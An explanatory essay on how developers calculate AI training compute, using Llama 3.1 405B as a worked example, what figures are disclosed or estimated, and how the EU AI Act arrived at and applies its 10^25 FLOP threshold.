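# How developers count training compute, and what the count means for treaty thresholds

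## What training compute is and how it is measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute measures work, not speed, so a developer can reach the same total with many chips in two months or with few chips in several years. Lawmakers use the total to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and United States rules have used 10^26. Developers calculate the total either from the model's design or from the chips and hours they used, and the two calculations seldom agree exactly.

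### Models, tokens and training runs

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. It is a good worked example because Meta published nearly all the numbers needed to calculate its training compute.

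A training run sets the model's parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and measures how far the predictions were from the tokens that came next. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process with the next batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run, on a schedule of 1.2 million steps.

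Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training comes first and is usually by far the largest. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which was 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama. Meta split most of that text into sequences of about 8,000 tokens. Near the end it used longer sequences, up to 128,000 tokens, for a stage of roughly 800 billion tokens. Post-training covers all later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the parameters. The Llama Team ran six rounds of post-training, each with fine-tuning on good answers followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. It avoided more complex reinforcement learning methods, which it considered less stable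 and harder to scale. Developers test and release the model last.

Post-training used to take little compute compared with pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that Llama's fine-tuning used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training compute. They had to guess the batch size, and they counted only one set of 9,000 steps although Meta ran six rounds, so the 1% is a rough indication at best. They cite an estimate of 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025.

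### Why regulators count operations

Training compute can be calculated before a model exists, whereas the model's capabilities, which regulators would rather know, can only be tested afterward. A developer sets the number of parameters and tokens before the run starts, and those two numbers are enough to work out the total. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that it rises with the money spent, which keeps attention on the richest developers. Developers also have a reason not to cut compute, because doing so ordinarily produces a weaker model.

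Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error. Meta used this relationship to plan Llama. It trained small models with at most 10^22 FLOP each, combined the results with those from its older Llama 2 models, and forecast how the full model would score on a set of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the full run was thousands of times larger than any of the small ones.

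The link between training compute and performance is much weaker for single skills than for average performance. Erben and colleagues cite a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Fine-tuning on well-chosen synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute says that thresholds based directly on capabilities would be preferable once the methods are mature. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, but regulators hold much the same view. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect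 proxy" but use it as the most suitable approach at present.

The Commission also has an administrative reason for using compute. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, so a single threshold can cover both. Figures in *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, show why size alone would mislead. A Llama model and a Qwen model both have 8 billion parameters. The Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the Qwen model was trained on 36 trillion tokens using 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much compute.

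### Counting from the architecture

Take one parameter and one token. In the forward pass the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations. The backward pass repeats this work twice over: once to find how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, so that the calculation can continue into the layer before it, and once to find how the error depends on the parameter itself. That makes four more, and six in all. For N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore

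C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Each of the three terms depends on an unstated convention. The factor of six is based on counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Some developers count the pair as one, which halves the total. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, says on its methods page, *Estimation*, that it converts such figures to the two-operation count because chip makers rate their chips that way.

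D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer went through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, so D is 10 trillion.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters active for each token. Such a model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, and the parameters a token doesn't use add no operations. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token therefore takes as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 40 billion.

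Llama 3.1 405B is an ordinary "dense" model, in which every token passes through every parameter. So:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is also the figure that Meta gives for pre-training.

The simple formula leaves out some of the multiplications in a language model's attention layers, which relate each token to the other tokens in the same stretch of text. These multiplications involve pairs of tokens and no parameters, and their number per token grows with the length of the stretch. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that Meta used, publishes a fuller count for this model of 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is 2.65 × 10^12 per token, compared with 2.43 × 10^12 from the simple formula, and nearly all of the difference comes from attention between tokens. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's count gives about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Erben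 and colleagues, who allowed for the long stretches near the end of pre-training, arrived at 4.06 × 10^25. They put the gap from the simple formula at about 6% and recommend the simple formula for most purposes.

That advice holds only while most training text comes in short stretches. At 131,072 tokens, attention between tokens would take 3.2 × 10^12 operations per token by NVIDIA's formula, more than the simple formula's entire count. Erben and colleagues therefore want a fuller count if developers ever train mainly on stretches above 100,000 tokens. The Commission's safeguard is weaker. It treats the simple formula as reliable when a model has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and every language model that a regulator would care about has far more parameters than that, so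 all of them pass the test.

### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the machines:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the chip maker's rated maximum, in operations per second. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. If a developer adds chips halfway through a run, the Commission instructs it to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results.

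Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card covers all three sizes of the model and lists 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip for the 405B version. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by time, so this figure already combines the first two terms.

- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- At the H100's peak of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, that would be 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP.
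- At 41% utilisation, which Meta achieved on 16,384 chips, it is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta also reports utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips and 38% for the stage that trains on long stretches of text. With those figures, the estimate ranges from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is 10–25% above the result of the simple formula.

Lost time explains some of the excess, and perhaps all of it. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them due to faulty hardware, and reports the share of time spent on useful training only as "higher than 90%". If the published chip-hours include the outages, and 10% of those hours were idle, the total falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed count. The match may be luck, because Meta describes the hours only as the total time required for training, which could include post-training. Its paper also does not make clear whether the 800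 billion tokens of long text are part of the 15.6 trillion or additional to them.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA's count per sequence, multiplied out | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| The same, less 10% for lost time | 4.05 × 10^25 |

The two methods are also not fully independent. The utilisation figures that developers publish are usually model FLOP utilisation, which a developer calculates by multiplying the operations per token, derived from the architecture, by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Multiplying this figure by peak speed and time therefore reproduces the architecture count. When the hardware method uses a developer's own utilisation figure, it mostly tests whether the chip-hours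 and the token count are consistent. An outsider who has to guess the utilisation makes a separate but imprecise calculation. For Llama's chip-hours, guesses between 20% and 60% give totals from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25 operations.

### How far the two methods disagree

Llama is a favourable case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In earlier work that the study cites, the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two, but with a standard deviation this large, some of the 23 pairs of estimates probably did.

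Their proposal is that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare the geometric mean, the square root of the product, with the threshold. If the lower estimate is *a* and the higher is 1.4*a*, the geometric mean is √1.4 × *a*, or about 1.18*a*. It does not matter which method gave the higher number. For Llama the result would be √(3.8 × 4.5) × 10^25, or 4.1 × 10^25. (An annex to the same study speaks of the harmonic mean instead. At a factor of 1.4 that gives 1.17*a*, so little hangs on it, but a legal text would have to pick one.)

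Averaging works well against random errors but less well against the errors in the Llama example, which have known causes and directions. If one estimate is too low because it omits attention, or too high because it includes outages, the mean still contains roughly half of that error, so it would be better to correct the estimate first.

Sources also disagree about which method a regulator should trust if it wants only one. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method because it is simple, captures any training technique that runs on the developer's own chips, and reveals less about the model's design. But chip-hours don't show which technique used which operations, so a rule that exempts some techniques needs the architecture method. Epoch AI prefers the architecture method whenever it has the details, because the hardware method relies on a utilisation figure that is often a guess. The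 Frontier Model Forum accepts both methods but calls the architecture method more precise and often preferable. I think these preferences differ because of who is counting, since a developer knows its own architecture and a regulator may find chips easier to inspect. The Commission leaves the choice to the developer.

### Precision, recomputation and tolerances

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count each operation once, whatever the format. The reason, according to Erben and colleagues, is that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. In NVIDIA's benchmark for Llama, one training step on 576 H100 chips takes 17.5 seconds in 16-bit arithmetic and 11.0 seconds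 in 8-bit, for the same number of operations. Switching to 8 bits would therefore let a developer do more training under a limit on chip-hours, but not under a limit on operations.

The hardware method has to use the chip's peak speed for the number format in use. The H100's peak is 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit and 1,979 × 10^12 in 8-bit, so a developer who takes the wrong line from the data sheet doubles or halves the result. When a chip runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the compute.

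They make one exception to equal counting, for models such as BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. They get this figure by dividing six by 38.3, the ratio of energy used per operation. This is unconvincing because the thresholds don't measure energy, and an addition is still an operation. The discount would reduce the count for a run of 10^26 operations to 2.6 × 10^24.

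Developers often save memory through recomputation, which means discarding some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Forum and the Commission both exclude these extra operations, reasoning that they don't improve the model's capabilities. Model FLOP utilisation also excludes them, but a direct count of the operations the chips performed would include them. The choice makes little difference for Llama, since Meta trained it on sequences of 8,000 tokens without recomputation.

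All these estimates carry some error, and the published tolerances differ in size and in what they cover. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the small operations that rescale numbers between layers. The simple formula narrowly fails that standard for Llama, where its result is about 6% below the detailed count.

The Commission is more lenient and accepts any method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, provided the developer documents its assumptions. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it tolerates larger overestimates than underestimates. If the two methods differ by the average factor of 1.4, a developer who reports the higher figure when the lower one is right is off by 29%, which is within the margin, while one who reports the lower figure when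 the higher one is right is off by 40%, which is outside it.

The 20% allowance in the JRC study would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than a fifth of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Erben and colleagues chose the number by rounding up the 18% that remains after taking the geometric mean, and they argue that thresholds set in powers of ten can tolerate errors of this size. This is true for Llama, since every figure in the table is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26. The analogy with measurement error is weaker, though, because omissions always lower the count, whereas estimates can err in either direction. This benefits a developer whose model is just above a threshold.

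## What developers know that outsiders have to estimate

The calculation for Llama was possible because Meta published the model's parameters, tokens, chip-hours and utilisation. Few developers of the largest models still publish these figures. According to *Research and Development*, a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also disclosed less about its next flagship, Llama 4, which it released without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

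### Who holds which figure

Counting training compute under the EU's rules can require more than the four figures Meta gave, because the cumulative total also includes work such as generating synthetic data. Lawmakers and developers disagree about whether some of the items below should count, but nobody can apply a rule on them, or work out its effects, without the numbers.

| Figure | What the public can see | What a cloud provider could see | Who has the exact number |
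|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Known for models with downloadable parameters, seldom for others | Nothing direct | Developer |
| Tokens in each training stage | Some open developers publish a total | Nothing direct | Developer |
| Chip-hours | Some open developers publish them | Yes, for rented chips | Developer and cloud provider |
| Utilisation | Rarely published | A rough estimate from chip activity | Developer |
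| Attempts generated in reinforcement learning | Almost nothing | Chip activity, but not its purpose | Developer |
| Synthetic data, kept and thrown away | Sometimes the source, hardly ever the amount discarded | Chip activity, but not its purpose | Whoever ran the generating model |
| Teacher models | Sometimes a name | Nothing direct | The teacher's owner |
| Abandoned runs | At best a firm's total research spending | Chip activity, but not its purpose | Developer |

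Cloud firms know a good deal about chip-hours from the records they keep for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues explain how a regulator could use these records. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks, it probably carried out a large training run. The hardware method, with an assumed utilisation, then gives an upper bound on the run's size. The bound covers everything the customer did on those chips, including experiments and work for other models. It is also less useful when the cloud firm and the developer are the same company, as at Google.

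The developer's own records are better than outside estimates, but they are still incomplete. When two jobs share a chip, current tools cannot measure the utilisation of each one separately. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so complete logs for each chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead. They also expect any major developer to track its compute spending closely because the sums are so large. They think developers guard the architecture and dataset size most closely, while utilisation is usually less sensitive.

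Developers don't have every number either. A firm that buys answers from another company's model through an online interface and trains on them knows how many answers it received but not how many operations each one took. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way, and only Anthropic could say how many FLOP those exchanges took.

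Abandoned runs and experiments are the hardest part of training compute to see from outside, and they probably use a lot of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They could estimate the shares for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese firms, only because the two had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish accounts. The OpenAI figure comes from investor documents that journalists had seen. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations may be higher than their share of spending. The accounts also don't separate failed runs from synthetic data or small tests.

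Even researchers who specialise in disclosure do not ask for everything in the table. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates companies on 100 indicators, among them the compute used for the final run, the compute with experiments included, and the sources and the purpose of synthetic data. None covers the amount of synthetic data discarded or the number of attempts in reinforcement learning.

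### What the EU's advisers had to go on

The JRC study is the most detailed public attempt to define what should count as training compute, but Erben and colleagues wrote it with little inside information. They state in a footnote that much of their guidance generalizes from limited data and informal discussions with AI company employees. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had released reasoning models by then, but only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute. Erben and colleagues add that they would probably have recommended different things a year earlier.

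This matters most for reinforcement learning. The study has only one reference point for a reasoning model, a figure of about 20% of compute spent after pre-training for DeepSeek-R1, and it warns that this figure may not be representative. It also acknowledges limited insight into how these training steps work and says that definitive guidance would require more technical detail. The informal discussions may well have been accurate, but other researchers cannot check them.

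The study is also not fully independent of the best-known outside estimates. One of its four authors is Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, and several of its charts use Epoch AI's data. Agreement between the study and Epoch AI's database is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### How outsiders estimate the rest

In episode 37 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Sevilla said that developers seldom report compute in a straightforward way, so his team does "a bit of detective work" to find out which chips a developer used and for how long. He said many entries in the database involve "a lot of guesswork".

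When Epoch AI lacks the details to use either the architecture method or the hardware method, it estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

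Epoch AI tested this approach by hiding the compute of models for which it already had a figure. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Although the average error is smaller than the factor of ten between thresholds, two of the seven estimates put a model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24.

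The method also fails for the models that now matter most. Reasoning models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without any extra training, so Epoch AI does not apply the method to them. Newer models in general get better scores from the same training compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overstate how much compute the newer ones used.

Each entry in the main database carries a confidence label, which stands for a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of 31. On its methods page Epoch AI gives GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. Its central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. A factor of 31 either way runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which takes in both the EU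 and the US threshold with room to spare. (Elsewhere Epoch AI labels the same figure "low-precision" rather than "speculative", so the full range may be too pessimistic.)

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no estimate for eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 it gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a probable range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the US threshold. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also used at least 10^25 FLOP.

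Reasonable estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, those ranges imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations. Even with the fewest chips and the shortest run, utilisation would have to be about 21% to match the benchmark estimate. Only the hardware-based estimate puts the model above the US threshold.

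Outsiders can compare GPT-5's training compute with GPT-4.5's, but they have no figure for it. According to Epoch AI's September 2025 newsletter, OpenAI very likely used less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Even less is public about training compute in 2026. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025, and training compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year. Public information doesn't show whether the newer flagship models all used less compute than Grok 4, or whether at least one used more and its developer has not said so.

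Outsiders can estimate a whole company's compute better than a single model's. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes Epoch AI's estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. These estimates help a regulator decide which firms could have crossed a threshold, but they do not give the training compute for any one model.

### When a developer knows, and what it has to report

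The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known" that it will. Developers plan large runs and reserve chips in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the two-week period begins. If it is under, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's lifecycle.

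Erben and colleagues give three different estimates of when the "known" point comes. According to their executive summary, developers are reasonably certain one to three weeks before pre-training begins. According to a recommendation a few lines later, they settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before. The timeline in the body of the study places the commitment of resources, its preferred trigger, between two weeks and a few days before. If the deadline is two weeks after the "known" point, a developer who knows four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts, while one who knows three days ahead can wait until eleven days into the run. Eleven days is still early in a run of two to six months, so the difference matters only if the regulator wants to act before training begins.

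The dispute over weeks also matters less for the biggest models. By the study's own timeline, a developer knows its maximum available compute and approximate parameter count 3 to 12 months ahead. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to overestimate by a factor of 50 to end up below the EU threshold, so it can hardly claim that it needs the final configuration to know whether it will cross. Finding out late is a problem for models close to the threshold, especially if the developer decides after pre-training how much reinforcement learning to add.

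The notification can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of the method, including any approximations. The rules allow a 30% margin, which around 2.3 runs from 1.6 to 3.0, so two figures are more precise than the rules require. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to also report the chips planned for each training phase, expected utilisation, architecture, dataset size and a timetable, with further submissions after training and once the model is final. Most of the figures in the table above can be left out of the first notice, though the Commission can request documentation later. Providers send the notice through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so the notices will not fill the gaps in public databases.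 Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who fail to comply.

### Whom the drafters can ask

Drafters of a counting rule need to know how much compute each item uses. Suppose they want to exempt discarded synthetic data because they believe generating it takes little compute. Only developers know whether this is true, and each developer also knows whether the exemption would bring its own model below the threshold. The JRC study's allowance for techniques that together use less than 20% of compute has the same weakness, since the developer supplies the percentage.

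There is still a good case for relying on developers. They have the measurements, while outsiders must rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two or much more. Developers also see new training methods first, and the field moves fast enough that the JRC advice would have changed within a year. They can also say which distinctions their records support. For instance, a rule that exempts one kind of work on a shared chip may force a firm to move that work to separate hardware just to count it. Erben and colleagues used an industry association's measurement guidance as the baseline for their annex, and it is hard to see what other source that detailed they could have used.

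A developer can give accurate answers and still influence the result by choosing what to mention. Other sources can help, but each has only part of the information. Academics and groups such as Epoch AI can test whether a claim fits the public evidence, but they have almost no information on reinforcement learning or discarded data. Open developers publish real numbers, but these may not hold for closed firms, and Llama 4 showed that a company can stop publishing at any time. Former staff know what the internal records contain and no longer answer to the firm, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or kept shares, and their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Cloud and chip companies can check the hardware figures, but the developers are their customers and sometimes their partners. For example, Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used in 2024.

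Compulsory disclosure has worked better than any of these, at least for spending. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their research compute costs to sell shares, and Denain and Wu expect more such data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. Treaty drafters could likewise require developers to report the quantities in the table, in confidence and with penalties for false statements, before deciding which quantities should count. The information would still come from the developers, but they would not be allowed to leave out inconvenient figures.

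## How the European Union arrived at 10^25

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP entered the AI Act late in a legislative process that began in 2021. Leaked drafts and press reports show roughly when it appeared, and the Commission has since explained its purpose. Nobody has published why negotiators chose 10^25 instead of 10^24 or 10^26, so any account of that choice is partly guesswork.

### Two positions without a compute figure

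The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to what people used them for. It banned some uses and set strict rules for others. A company that supplied only the underlying model just had to cooperate with whoever built a product on it. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written shortly after the final deal, the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, at first explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The Council agreed in December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to extend some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems, though a developer could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

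The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Article 28b of its text required developers of "foundation models", a common name for large general models, to test them with independent experts, document them and register them in an EU database. As Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* points out, these duties applied whatever the model's risk category. Generative models had some extra duties, but nothing in the article depended on training compute. (A later article on the same site, Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, calls the Parliament's regime "tiered", which fits only in the sense that generative models had those extra duties.)

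Representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. After the meeting of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to agreeing on two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed the Parliament's approach, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules and, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, no sanctions at first. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's note from that month, attributes their opposition to pressure from AI companies in the three countries.

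The Commission offered a compromise that kept the two tiers and weakened the rules overall. Agence Europe reported in *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* that, on the eve of a meeting of ambassadors on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the version put forward by Spain, which then chaired the Council. A law with two tiers needs a test for the upper one, and negotiators turned to compute.

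### The figure appears

The 10^25 figure appears in a leaked negotiating text, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name is dated 6 December, the day the last trilogue began. The text already contains most of the mechanism that became law: a presumption above 10^25 FLOP, the developer's right to contest it, and the Commission's power to change the number. It also looks hurried, since one of its two criteria for classifying a model refers to itself.

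By 7 December, after a 22-hour first session, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report by the news site Euractiv that the agreement automatically classified every model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as "systemic". Agence Europe described the agreed approach as close to the Commission's compromise. The negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act on the night of 8 December.

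The choice of number had been open until shortly before. A memo from the weeks around the last trilogue, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), describes the thresholds as "hotly debated", with proposals from 10^21 to 10^26. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, counted how many private-sector models each of the higher options would have caught:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models above it | Developers |
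|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 10^25 | 2 | OpenAI and, still to be confirmed, Inflection |
| 10^26 | 0 | None |

On this count, 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would have covered any model. The memo lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the threshold. Negotiators may have chosen the number to fit GPT-4, but no public document shows that they used this table or one like it. The GPT-4 figure was also a weak basis for a law, since it matches Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

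The table gives only limited support to another possible explanation, that the three resisting governments pushed the number up to protect their own companies. None of the six developers above 10^24 was European, so a threshold of 10^24 would also have exempted Europe's existing models. The higher threshold did leave European firms more room to grow, and a threshold of 10^21 or 10^22 might have covered some of them immediately.

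According to Kutterer, the idea of a compute threshold came from outside the EU institutions. She credits the "Center for AI Governance", but the source she cites is a 2022 paper on trends in training compute, which is weak evidence for who brought the idea to Brussels. She also points to a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold. The US government used 10^26 in an executive order that October, and Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* noted at the time that the EU's number was lower. Kutterer could not tell how the lower number related to the July 2023 paper's idea of "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and nothing published since has settled the question.

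### What the Commission has said about GPT-4 and Gemini

Commission officials briefed journalists on 11 December 2023, three days after the deal. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an official said they had picked a number that could roughly capture the frontier models of the day. The official declined to confirm that GPT-4 or Google's Gemini was above the threshold. Companies would have to measure their own compute, because no official source of compute figures existed for any model. The Commission also said that negotiators had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models and had not written the rules with certain companies in mind.

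This is the closest thing to an official explanation from the time, but its two halves are hard to reconcile. Choosing a number to capture the frontier models requires some idea of how much compute those models used. The official mentioned that the scientific literature associated numbers of this size with the most advanced models, so the Commission most likely relied on published estimates and did not want to vouch for them. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* concluded from the same briefing that it was "completely unclear" to whom the stricter rules would apply.

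Outsiders were more willing to name the models covered. In a statement dated 9 December, Hacker (2023) wrote that to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold, which he thought was too high for that reason. He relied on The Future Society's memo, so his list doesn't independently confirm what the negotiators intended.

Later official documents repeat the threshold's purpose but give no calculation for the number. The March 2025 version of the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Erben and colleagues, writing for the JRC, say only that negotiators "likely" set the number to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

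The same study's preface suggests that much of the technical work came afterward. The Joint Research Centre had supported the legislation since 2020, but it began an internal study of compute, capabilities and systemic risk only after the December 2023 deal. One clear conclusion of the internal study was that more research was necessary.

### What happens when a model crosses the threshold

The Act's upper tier is for any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", where systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, but this doesn't automatically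 place it in the upper tier, despite what early reports suggested.

The provider must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers who release their models under open-source licences lose the exemptions they would otherwise have.

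Article 52 allows the provider to contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 should have a better chance than one at 3 × 10^26. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, and a provider that postponed its duties while waiting for an answer may have breached them.

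Kutterer compares this procedure with the one that lets large technology companies contest their status as "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Under the EU's law on online platforms, by contrast, a company has to go to court to contest its status. She suspects that negotiators knew so little about the risks specific to these AI models that they gave developers the easier route.

The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the results of capability tests and the number of users. In the version of the deal that Kutterer analysed, negotiators presumed that a model had a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access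 to it. The provider of a model above 10^25 has to show that it is harmless enough, but the Commission has to find a model below 10^25 and justify placing it in the upper tier.

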